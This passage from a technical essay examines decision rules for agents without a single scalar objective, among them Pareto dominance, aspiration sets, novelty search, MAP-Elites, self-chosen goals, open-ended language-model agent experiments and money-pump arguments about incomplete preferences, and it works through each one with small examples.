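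Learning from such labels is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that when there are two or more criteria, no model that meets their conditions gives a convex loss, which would have no false low points where training could get stuck. They also assume that the designer knows how many criteria there are. Finding the smallest number of criteria that reproduces a given finite partial order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

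### Dominance over whole trajectories

Pareto dominance can compare individual trajectories as well as the averages of policies. *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes understanding intelligence in this way. Its dominance relation is the survey robot's rule applied to accumulated costs instead of counts, so it guides the agent but leaves some pairs of trajectories unranked.

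What they add is the idea of a Pareto trap, a group of trajectories that no small change improves, even though some distant trajectory dominates them. To get there, the agent would have to accept a temporary loss. They illustrate this with a model of six states, numbered 0 to 5, in which an agent starts at 0 and takes 30 steps. Each action has an immediate cost and an opportunity cost. In state $s$ these are:

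| Action | Effect | Immediate cost | Opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | stay in the same state | $0.1+0.05s$ | $1/(s+1)$ |
| Explore | move up one state | 0.8 | $0.5+0.3(5-s)$ |
| Restructure | jump to a random state, no lower | 2.0 | $1+0.4(5-s)$ |

The "point-wise" agent adds the two costs of each action and takes the action with the lowest sum. In state 0 the sums are 1.1, 2.8 and 5.0, so it always exploits and ends with total costs of (3, 30). The "trajectory-dominant" agent reaches higher states. Truong and Truong conclude that the first agent is caught in a trap that the second has escaped.

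By their definition it isn't a trap. Exploiting in state 0 at every step is the only way to keep the immediate cost as low as 3, so no other trajectory dominates this one. An agent that explores three times and then exploits has costs of (9.15, 11.85), which are incomparable with the (3, 30) from staying in state 0. If we add the two costs, exploring first is better, with a total of 21 rather than 33, and an ordinary agent that minimised this sum over all 30 steps would leave state 0. The agent that stays there does so because it looks only one step ahead.

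The second agent restructures a tenth of the time and otherwise explores below state 3 and exploits from there on, without comparing trajectories. The model is therefore evidence only that a short-sighted agent can get stuck, not that dominance over trajectories helps an agent. In an appendix, Truong and Truong say that traps do not arise when an agent compares full trajectories without local constraints. They also use a scalar to define an agent's "intelligence ceiling", which is the highest value that some scalarisation takes within a trap.

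### Aiming for a region

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a target region, called an aspiration set. The agent's task is to bring its vector of expected totals, one for each criterion, inside this region. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. Eleven pieces would miss the target, just as nine would. Dima and colleagues hope that such targets will avoid the extreme behaviour that can result from maximising a badly chosen reward.

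SatisfIA, a research project on agents of this kind, explains the method for a single total with another shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability two thirds. At the market it buys either one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is an average of three apples and the agent takes public transport.

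1. At the market the agent can average anything from 3 to 6 apples. Before it sets out by public transport, the range is two thirds of that, or 2 to 4.
2. The target of 3 lies halfway along the range from 2 to 4.
3. If the agent arrives in time, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new range, halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5.
4. It buys one pack or two with equal probability. This averages 4.5 apples at the market, and 3 over the whole plan.

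With several criteria, the achievable values form a region instead of a range. Dima and colleagues approximate this region with a simple shape whose corners are the values of reference policies. They use one more policy than there are criteria, so two criteria give a triangle. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks its target to keep it achievable. If the model of the environment is correct and the starting target overlaps the shape, the method is guaranteed to meet the target on average. The proof assumes a finite environment in which no state recurs.

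The guarantee doesn't cover individual outcomes. On the shopping trip above, the agent comes home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with a probability of one third. SatisfIA gives the more alarming example of an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet the target exactly by choosing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect at random, with suitable probabilities.

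Usually, however, many policies meet the same target, so the agent can use secondary criteria to choose among them. A preference for less variation would favour walking to the market and buying one pack, which gives three apples every time. Other suggested criteria favour policies that change the environment less. A maximising agent has much less freedom to choose, because often only one policy, or a few similar ones, achieves the maximum.

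Dima and colleagues state that the agent never combines its metrics into a single value. This is true of the agent's goal, but its planning does use scalars. To find the feasible range of a single total, the agent computes the policies that maximise and minimise it. With several criteria, each corner of the feasible region comes from a policy that maximises some weighted sum of them. Secondary criteria such as variation are also scores, and they affect which policy the agent selects.

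Suppose the survey robot's target is to average at least two areas and two samples per trip. Route C meets the target, as does choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss, but A, B and D on their own don't. Like any division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, this target ranks every pair of policies, so it fails the openness test. The score that reproduces the ranking, 1 for policies that meet the target and 0 for the rest, isn't the expected value of any score for single trips, because A and B each get 0 and the coin toss between them gets 1. If the designer adds a preference for less variation, the robot takes route C.

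## Novelty, curiosity and diversity as guides to exploration

The criteria so far, such as areas mapped or clearance from an obstacle, all describe something a designer wants. An agent can also explore without such criteria. Researchers often make this possible with an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, independent of any task. For instance, a robot might get a higher reward for entering a room it has rarely visited. This reward is still a number, and in most cases it ranks every pair of histories, although it looks like a promising directional structure because it doesn't specify a destination.

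### Intrinsic rewards

Under a count bonus, the agent earns a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to each state. A robot that spends three steps in room X earns 1 + 0.707 + 0.577, or about 2.28. If it visits X, Y and X instead, it earns 1 + 1 + 0.707, or about 2.71.

The objective stays fixed even though the reward for entering room X falls with each visit. Every history has a fixed score. For example, X, X, X always scores 2.28, and X, Y, X always scores 2.71. Like the preference for trips that mix mapping and sampling, the bonus violates temporal γ-indifference, but adding the tallies to the robot's state turns it into an ordinary Markov reward.

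Another common method trains a model to predict the agent's next observation and rewards the agent more for larger prediction errors. Familiar places become predictable, so their reward fades and the agent moves on. This fails when something can't be learned, such as random static on a television, because the reward doesn't fade. Suppose the robot can visit either a television showing static or a workshop whose machines its model gradually learns to predict.

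| Visit | Error in the workshop | Error at the television |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An agent that seeks the largest error goes to the workshop twice, then switches to the television and stays there. A reward for learning progress avoids this because it equals the drop in error. The agent then receives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the workshop and nothing at the television. Without discounting, the workshop rewards add up to 0.6, which is the first error minus the last because the intermediate errors cancel, so the total measures how much the model has improved. A room of pure noise and a room the model has fully learned both give zero reward, which makes them tied rather than incomparable.

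Empowerment looks ahead instead. It measures how much the agent's actions can affect the state it ends up in:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(a;s'),$$

where $a$ is a sequence of actions, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, meaning how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot on an open floor that can stay put or move to any of four neighbouring squares has $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three squares, which gives 1.58 bits, and if its wheels jam it has none.

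An agent that maximises empowerment leaves the corner, and may also gather keys or other resources that give it more options. But once it reaches the place with the most options, it has no reason to move on.

Maximum occupancy of future paths rewards an agent for using its options as well as having them. In the simplest version, the agent receives a reward of $-\ln \pi(a\mid s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. On average, this equals the entropy bonus for unpredictable actions, but here it is the whole reward. (Other versions add a similar term for unlikely next states.) An agent that chooses evenly among four actions receives 1.39 per step, while one with a flat battery, which can only stay where it is, receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing evenly among four actions forever gives a total discounted reward of about 13.9. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid flat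 batteries and dead ends without an explicit penalty, and no state it reaches gives it a reason to stop.

This reward depends on the policy as well as the history, because the same step earns less if the policy made it more likely. It still ranks every pair of policies, but it violates independence, as any entropy bonus does.

### Searching for novelty alone

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects some of them, and makes altered copies for the next generation. It normally selects by fitness, a score for progress towards an objective. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that fitness can be deceptive, because the steps that lead to a solution may not look like progress.

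They tested this by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. A controller's fitness score was higher the closer the robot finished to the exit, measured in a straight line. Some dead ends lie close to the exit, so a search by fitness tends to accumulate controllers that drive into them. To get out, the robot would first have to move away from the exit, which would lower its fitness.

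Novelty search ignores the exit. It records where each robot finishes and scores the controller by the average distance to the $k$ nearest other finishing points:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

A robot that drives into a crowded dead end therefore scores low, even if it is near the exit. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) points out that the rest of the algorithm is the same as in ordinary evolution. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than objective-based search in the maze and in a task where a two-legged robot had to learn to walk. In the harder mazes, novelty search almost always succeeded, while objective-based search almost always failed.

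These results show that a search can reach a goal without aiming for it, but not that it can do so without limits. The walls of a maze leave only so many places to finish, so a search that keeps trying new ones is likely to reach the exit eventually, but *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones* reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) accordingly combines it with selection by a person.

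Novelty search also keeps an archive of past behaviours, which changes which solutions count as novel. Suppose four robots finish 2, 3, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor, and $k$ is 2. The robot at 9 metres scores 6, because its two nearest neighbours are both 6 metres away, while each robot at 3 metres scores 0.5. Some generations later, the archive holds the points 8, 9 and 10, and the current population has one robot at 3 metres and one at 9. The robot at 9 metres now scores 0.5 and the robot at 3 metres scores 5.5, so their ranking has reversed.

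In this example the archive has sent the search back towards its starting point. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue that an archive can make such backtracking possible and that backtracking is often useful, although researchers often say that an archive prevents it. They see offsetting biases in the search as a key effect of the archive. For instance, small changes to a controller may nearly always lead to the same part of the maze, and an archive full of points from there steers the search towards other parts.

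*BR-NS* (2021) defines the novelty objective separately for each generation, so novelty search has no fixed goal for individual solutions. The paper also cites work suggesting that the search as a whole moves towards an even spread of the archive over the whole behaviour space, if that space is bounded. Within any one generation, novelty search still ranks solutions by a single number, so the ranking changes between generations but never leaves two solutions incomparable.

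The designer also decides what counts as a behaviour. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that the behaviour space needs to be tailored to the problem using prior knowledge of the task. In the maze, only the robot's final position is recorded, so two robots that take different routes to the same point count as identical. If the designer recorded average speed instead, the search would spread out over speeds. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the exploration and the diversity it achieves depend on the beliefs of whoever chose the behaviour space.

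### Comparing only similar solutions

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user picks some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm repeatedly copies solutions from its archive, alters the copies, measures them, and assigns each to a cell. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a new solution enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it is better than the solution already there, which it then replaces.

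Suppose the survey robot's designer sorts routes by the part of the site they cover and measures quality by the number of areas mapped.

| Cell | Route in the archive | New route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 areas | 3 areas | the archive keeps the old route |
| East | 2 areas | 3 areas | the new route replaces the old one |
| South | none | 1 area | the new route enters |

The southern route enters although it maps fewer areas than any route already in the archive. If $c(x)$ is the cell of a route and $q(x)$ is its quality, the rule for comparing routes is

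$$x \succsim y \iff c(x)=c(y)\ \text{and}\ q(x)\ge q(y).$$

This relation is a preorder, and it passes all three tests. It excludes the northern route with three areas when the one with four is available. Routes in different cells are incomparable, so no route is best overall if at least two cells contain routes. No single number can reproduce the relation exactly, by the argument about incomparable pairs.

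The answer changes when we compare whole archives. One archive is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every cell, with empty cells counted as zero. This is Pareto dominance with one criterion per cell, and it leaves many pairs of archives unranked. Unlike with areas and samples, though, improving one cell doesn't make another worse, so a better northern route leaves the southern cell unchanged. An archive with the best possible route in every cell is therefore at least as good as every other archive, and once the search has found it, the search can't improve the archive any further. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* lists as a drawback that the algorithm cannot add kinds of cell that were missing from the original feature space.

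Researchers often summarise an archive by adding up the quality in its cells. After the changes in the table, the archive has 4, 3 and 1 areas in its cells, for a total of 8. An archive with 6, 1 and 0 has a total of 7. Neither archive dominates the other, but the first ranks higher by total. Ranking by total is a completion of the ordering, like ranking by the sum of areas and samples.

MAP-Elites would build the same archive at every step if it accepted whatever raises the sum instead of whatever is better in its own cell. Each new solution affects only one cell, so if every solution has positive quality, the sum rises exactly when the new solution fills an empty cell or beats the one already there. The two rules would differ if the archive had to lose a solution. If the robot had room for only two routes, maximizing the sum would mean dropping the southern route with one area, while the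 cell rule gives no reason to drop any of them.

MAP-Elites also needs a rule for choosing which solutions to copy. The original version picks them at random with equal probability, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization* reports that this works surprisingly well. Picking this way doesn't require deciding which cell matters most.

### Diversity from a scalar on sets

Varied behaviour can also be the best way to maximise a scalar objective. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) want language models to keep giving varied answers after training. They object to the two usual remedies because an entropy bonus gives every answer some probability, including very bad ones, and a diversity bonus can rank a policy with varied but poor answers above one with better answers.

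Their method, ROSA, treats diversity as a response to uncertainty about the reward. It draws $n$ answers independently from the policy, draws a reward function $R$ from a distribution, and scores the whole set by its best answer. In the basic version the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\ldots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_i R(Y_i)\Big].$$

Suppose half of a model's users want a serious poem and the other half want a funny one. Answer A satisfies only the first half, and answer B only the second. If the policy gives A with probability $p$ and draws two answers, the expected share of users satisfied by at least one of them is $1-\tfrac12[p^2+(1-p)^2]$. Always giving A scores 0.5, while choosing A or B with equal probability scores 0.75, the maximum. With only one draw, every value of $p$ scores 0.5, so there is no reason to vary the answer.

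GX-Chen and colleagues prove that when several reward functions are equally likely and each has its own single correct answer, the best policy gives every correct answer equal probability, provided it draws $n \geq 2$ answers. When the reward functions aren't equally likely, the best probabilities depend on $n$. For example, if four users in five want a serious poem, the best policy gives the serious poem a probability of 0.8 when it draws two answers, but only two thirds when it draws three.

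None of this requires the answers to be incomparable. The pair (A, B) scores 1, while (A, A) and (B, B) each score 0.5, so all the pairs can be ranked on one scale. An agent that could choose both answers together would pick (A, B) without randomizing. The coin toss is best only because the method draws the two answers independently. The objective's ranking of policies violates the independence axiom, since always answering A ties with always answering B, but a mixture of the two beats both.

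All the drives so far give guidance, so the other two tests separate them.

| Drive | Endpoint | Leaves pairs unranked? | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | None | No | One for each history |
| Prediction error | None, but it may settle on noise | No | One for each history, including the model's state |
| Learning progress | None named, but the reward stops when nothing is left to learn | No | One for each history, including the model's state |
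| Empowerment | The states with the most options | No | One for each state |
| Maximum occupancy | None | No | One for each policy |
| Novelty search | None named, but it may tend towards even coverage | No | One for each solution, recalculated every generation |
| MAP-Elites, between solutions | None | Yes | None matches exactly |
| MAP-Elites, between archives | The best solution in every cell | Yes | None matches exactly, but the sum reproduces each update |
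| ROSA | The best mix of answers | No | One for each policy |

### Agents that choose their own goals

An agent might choose new goals as it goes instead of pursuing a fixed one. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) describes such an agent with two nested decision problems. In the inner problem, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal. In the outer problem, it chooses the goal, and what it gains from each choice depends on its internal state. Gershman calls the outer problem's value function a subjective function.

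He wants a function that leads the agent to cover many goals, moves it on quickly once it has reached one, and is hard to game by declaring everything rewarding. Ordinary value won't do, since the agent would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach. His proposal is expected prediction error. The error here is the amount by which reward turns out better than expected, so unlike the curiosity reward above, it can be negative. Adding up the discounted errors makes the middle terms cancel again, leaving

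$$U_g=V_g-\hat V_g,$$

where $V_g$ is the value the agent can actually achieve by pursuing the goal and $\hat V_g$ is its current estimate. Take a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose each attempt ends when the robot arrives.

| Goal | Achievable value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exit two steps away, by a route the robot is still learning | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| A charging dock one step away, which it knows well | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
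| A locked roof | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The robot chooses the exit. After it learns the route, its estimate rises to 0.81, the prediction error falls to zero, and the exit loses its appeal. Gershman expects such an agent to keep looking for goals it doesn't yet know how to achieve, and calls this truly open-ended learning.

That depends on a supply of new goals. If the list of goals is fixed, every prediction error reaches zero once the estimates are right, and all the goals tie. Gershman also considers a weighted mixture of prediction error and ordinary value. With perfect estimates, any weight on ordinary value makes the agent prefer the goal with the highest value, which for this robot is the dock, so the mixture leads back to the fixed goal he wanted to avoid.

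The outer problem also ranks every pair of goals by a number, so the ordering of goals is not partial. Gershman acknowledges that one can always rewrite the two problems as one ordinary decision problem with a larger state. He gives good reasons to build the two-level version anyway, mainly that it explains human psychology better and is easier to compute, because the agent can plan in a smaller space once it has picked a goal.

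### Language models with no assigned task

A language model can propose goals in words, without a formula for choosing them. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading and writing files and asked it to set its own tasks. It solved the tasks well, but over many runs it kept choosing common exercises from training data, including a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. When it did not record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one again. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading them. Nachkov and colleagues accept that no agent is completely open-ended, because its prompt and implementation always constrain what it chooses.

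The wording of the prompt can affect whole populations of agents. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents running on a 32-billion-parameter model live on a grid, where they gather food, reproduce and leave written notes called artifacts. An agent dies when it runs out of energy, or after at most 100 time steps. The prompt had three versions. One gave only the physical rules, one added minimal guidance about understanding the environment, and one encouraged creativity.

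| Prompt | Average survival of the population, in time steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 107.8 | 9.62 |

The creative populations barely outlived their first generation because the agents wrote artifacts and neglected food and reproduction. Each average covers only five runs, so the small difference in survival between the first two rows means little, but the collapse in the third is unlikely to be chance. Although an instruction to be creative specifies no final state, here it crowded out everything else, as a badly chosen reward can.

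The agents still had some direction when they were given only the physical rules. They had personality traits, which their offspring inherited with small changes, and agents that didn't eat died.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) also removed the pressure to survive. They ran thirteen agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for thirty hours each on separate copies of a simulated island. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. It reset every hour, and the agents carried knowledge forward in written notes. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue.

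The agents climbed hills, stacked towers, tested how far they could throw things, and bowled a rock at cubes. They also learned from these activities. In a later test, experienced agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for agents without the notes.

One agent made a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, first checking a list of those it had already made. This is close to novelty search, with the list as the archive. The agent had also wrongly noted that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. It believed it couldn't climb, but an observer might conclude that it preferred drawing to climbing.

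The instructions described the agents as curious and easily bored, which could explain much of this. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without that description and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the full description, five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. (These agents also used different coding software, so the model may not account for the whole difference.)

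*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents in a game that people have played since 1986. Each player controls a small grid of pixels and sees everyone's grids joined in one picture. The game has no theme, score or way to win. Auber ran it in four phases.

1. With instructions only to observe the picture and do something together, the agents drew elaborate designs that had little to do with one another.
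2. Auber set a word limit for describing the picture and told any agent that couldn't keep to it to copy a neighbour. Simple shared forms began to spread.
3. A score for unexpectedness replaced the word limit. It equals the complexity of producing the picture minus the complexity of describing it, so it favours recognisable scenes. The agents completed one another's shapes, in one case into a cat drinking milk.
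4. Auber kept that score, asked the agents to predict the picture accurately as well, and showed them all a ranking of the best predictors. Some agents became leaders whom others copied, until a new pattern took over elsewhere.

The sessions lasted about an hour and had 9 to 25 agents, and Auber presents them as an exploration. The leaders in the last phase may owe their position to the visible ranking. Auber replies that some agents already attracted more copying in the second phase, before any ranking existed, but agrees that nobody has run the comparison that would settle the question.

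### What still selects the behaviour

The last two works dispute earlier claims of open-endedness. Cloos and colleagues grant that curiosity rewards and automatic task generators produce varied behaviour, but point out that an engineered signal, such as prediction error or novelty, still defines progress. Auber makes a similar point about recent multi-agent systems, in which an outside criterion of success still selects among emergent behaviours.

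The objection is correct about the drives in the table and partly correct about the two works themselves. Auber's third and fourth phases give the agents something to maximise or minimise, and Auber concedes it is more exact to say that nobody specified a collective end state. Only the first phase adds no criterion, and it produced no shared structure. On the island, no reward operated during the runs, but training had already shaped the models. The large differences between models suggest that training supplied much of the direction, although Cloos and colleagues don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

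However, no guide could satisfy the objection if it is taken literally, because any guide has to exclude some courses of action, and something has to determine which ones. The survey robot's designer chose the rule that excludes route D, but the rule is still a partial order. If nothing selected an agent's behaviour, the agent would fail the first test. The objection is useful when applied to the options that remain. If a model's training ranks all of them, the agent has a complete ranking even though nobody wrote it down.

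An experiment could use the small-improvement argument to test for such a ranking. Suppose an agent on the island builds towers about as often as it draws figures. A few extra cubes that make tower-building slightly better should make towers its regular choice if the two activities are tied, but should make little difference if they are incomparable. A single improvement wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent that has a complete ranking but chooses somewhat at random would also respond only a little. As the number of cubes grows, however, that agent should choose towers steadily more often, while an agent for which the activities are incomparable should show no such shift over a range of improvements.

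## Choosing between incomparable options

An agent on the island that finds building and drawing incomparable still has to spend the next hour on something, and its ordering doesn't determine which activity to choose. Over a series of choices, taking any undominated option each time can leave the agent worse off in every respect than it could have been, even though doing so seems harmless for a single choice.

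An agent with several objectives may still rank every pair of options, so having several isn't enough to create this problem. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who values both apples and oranges and may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven.

### When a best policy exists

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies runs of a fixed length with finitely many observations and actions. The agent's goal is a preference relation on probability distributions over trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, the distribution it leads to is at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to from there.

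A complete and transitive ranking doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. We can picture their counterexample as a button and a light. The agent acts twice, each time either pressing the button or leaving it alone. The light is off at first, and after each action it is on or off with equal probability. A run has a quiet opening if the agent leaves the button alone on its first action and the light stays off. A distribution's score is the expected number of presses if all its runs have a quiet opening, and minus that number otherwise.

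1. At the start, no policy can guarantee a quiet opening, because the light is random. The best plan is therefore never to press.
2. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone and the light stays off. Every run that is still possible has a quiet opening, so pressing now scores 1 and not pressing scores 0.
3. A policy that is best at the start is therefore not best after a quiet opening, and no policy is best at both points.

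Every distribution has a score, so the ranking is complete, but it lacks a property that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. Consistency requires that if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, then mixing each with the same $Z$ in the same proportions leaves the mixture with $X$ at least as good as the mixture with $Y$. This is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie, though not to reverse it.

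In one example, a designer considers some trajectories unacceptable and ranks any policy that might produce one below every policy that can't. The designer ranks the safe policies by expected value, and the risky ones only by their chance of an unacceptable trajectory. A policy that guarantees a value of 5 therefore ranks above one that guarantees 3, but if two policies each have a 10 per cent chance of an unacceptable trajectory and otherwise yield 5 and 3, they tie.

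The main theorem is that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy. The proof works backwards from the last step. After each history there are finitely many actions, so completeness ensures that at least one leads to a distribution at least as good as all the others, and the policy takes that action. Consistency ensures that improving what follows each possible observation can't make the whole worse.

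The ranking with unacceptable trajectories and a lexicographic order on expected totals both meet these conditions, but no reward expresses either. An agent can therefore have a best policy without a reward to maximise. The theorem doesn't cover the constrained goal with the moves L and R, where mixing reverses a preference and the best policy has to randomise.

The backward proof still needs completeness, because without it there may be no best action to choose at a given step. Some guarantees hold even without completeness. Any finite list of policies still includes an undominated one. If the agent compares totals by Pareto dominance, it can also still discard a dominated continuation, because adding the same earlier total to two continuations doesn't change how they compare.

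Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if, after every history, it does at least as well as it would by taking any other action once and then continuing as before. Under a partial order, a policy can be dominated even if it passes the natural replacement for this test, which is to check that no such change would be an improvement.

### Choosing one step at a time

Suppose the survey robot's trip has two stages, with gains written as (areas, samples). In the first stage, it can gain (3, 0) or (0, 1). In the second, it can gain (1, 0) or (0, 3). The possible totals are as follows.

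| | Then (1, 0) | Then (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| First (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 4) |

Neither option dominates the other at either stage. A robot that accepts any undominated option can therefore take (0, 1) and then (1, 0), for a total of (1, 1), when it could have had (3, 3).

Keeping a running total doesn't prevent this. After taking (0, 1), the robot has to choose between final totals of (1, 1) and (0, 4), which are incomparable. Checking one change at a time doesn't help either. Changing only the first choice gives (4, 0) and changing only the second gives (0, 4), and neither is better than (1, 1). The robot finds the improvement only if it considers changing both choices at once.

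If the robot tosses a fair coin at each stage, it ends with (1, 1) a quarter of the time. Its total over ten trips averages (20, 20), compared with (30, 30) if it chose (3, 3) every time. Planning each trip as a whole lets the robot avoid (1, 1), but if it picks at random from the three undominated totals, (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), it still averages only about (23.3, 23.3) over ten trips. This is because a trip with (4, 0) and another with (0, 4) add up to (4, 4), which is less than the (6, 6) from two trips with (3, 3).

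The robot can fix this by planning all ten trips together, but the same problem can then happen between one set of ten and the next. An agent that explores indefinitely has no final trip, so it can't avoid the problem by planning to the end.

### The money pump

A trader can exploit the same weakness. Suppose the robot plans to take route A+, which scores (5, 1). The trader offers to replace A+ with B, which scores (1, 4), and the robot may accept because the two are incomparable. The trader then offers to replace B with A, which scores (4, 1). The robot may accept again for the same reason, and it ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

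Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring of an option is a version that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe a repeatable cycle in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. In this cycle, the robot would swap B for A, use a little battery charge to upgrade A to A+, and then swap A+ for B. Each upgrade is an improvement, and the robot's preferences permit the other two swaps. After ten rounds, the robot has B again but has used battery charge ten times.

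Gustafsson argues from cases like this that rational preferences must be complete. The argument relies on several premises.

1. The agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise its loss could be due to ignorance.
2. Incomparability survives some small losses. If A+ and B are incomparable, then some slightly worse version of A+ is also incomparable with B.
3. What it is rational to choose at one point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
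4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. Preferences are irrational if they lead to such a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely that situation is.

When Gustafsson discusses cyclic preferences, he states the fifth premise for preferences that force a loss on the agent. The three engineers' majority vote, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, illustrates this. Suppose the robot has A and will receive up to three offers. The first is to keep A for good for a small fee. If the robot refuses, it is offered B, and if it refuses B, it is offered C.

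At the third offer, the robot would take C, which it prefers to A. Knowing this, it would take B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and the robot prefers A with slightly less charge to B, so it accepts the first offer and gives up charge to keep the route it already had. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because a strict preference determines every step.

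By contrast, a robot that swaps A+ for B and then B for A could have refused either offer without acting against any preference. The argument for completeness therefore needs the stronger premise that rational preferences must not even permit such a loss. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses this distinction and proposes a way for an agent to avoid the loss while keeping its preferences incomplete.

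### Refusing anything worse than a past option

Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, the robot refuses A because A is worse than A+. The rule also works in the two-stage trip if the robot applies it to whole plans. The robot turns down plans worth (4, 0) and (3, 3) when it takes (0, 1) first. A total of (1, 1) would be worse than (3, 3), so the robot takes (0, 3) next and finishes with (0, 4), which is undominated.

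Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down $X$ and now has to choose between $Y$ and $Z$. The rule excludes $Y$ because $Y$ is worse than $X$. This would force the agent to act against a strict preference if $Z$ were worse than $Y$. But then, by transitivity, $Z$ would also be worse than $X$, and an agent that had looked ahead would have taken $X$ rather than face two worse options.

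The rule conflicts with the third premise, since the choice between A and B now depends on an earlier offer of A+. An opponent can object that A+ is no longer available, and that another robot facing the same two routes would be free to take either. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to value an option differently because something better was once available.

Thornley's rule only determines which of two permitted choices the robot makes, without requiring it to value A any less. Thornley is also asking whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, while Gustafsson is asking whether rationality requires them. A designer who can build the rule into a robot can prevent the loss, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

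A simpler rule, which needs less memory, is to trade only for something strictly better. This protects the robot that starts with A+, but a robot that starts with A can miss an improvement. If the trader offers B for A and will then offer A+ for B, the robot refuses B because it isn't strictly better than A, and so never gets A+. Thornley makes this point in reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences.

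Under Thornley's rule, the robot has to remember the options it has turned down. If one refused option is worse than another, the robot can forget the worse one, because anything worse than it is also worse than the better one. The remaining list may still be long, particularly if each option is a whole plan.

Two robots in the same place, choosing between A and B, may also need to act differently. A robot that has refused A+ has to take B, while one that has refused a better version of B, with a score of (1, 5), has to take A. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that, when preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, an agent with limited memory can act optimally exactly when one action is best after all the histories it can't tell apart. A robot that can't tell these two histories apart has no single action that obeys Thornley's rule in both.

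The rule can also fail when the agent is surprised. Suppose the robot gives up A+ for B, and then a rockfall closes B, leaving only A and D. Both are worse than A+, so the rule permits neither. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the agent knows what is coming, but an exploring agent often doesn't.

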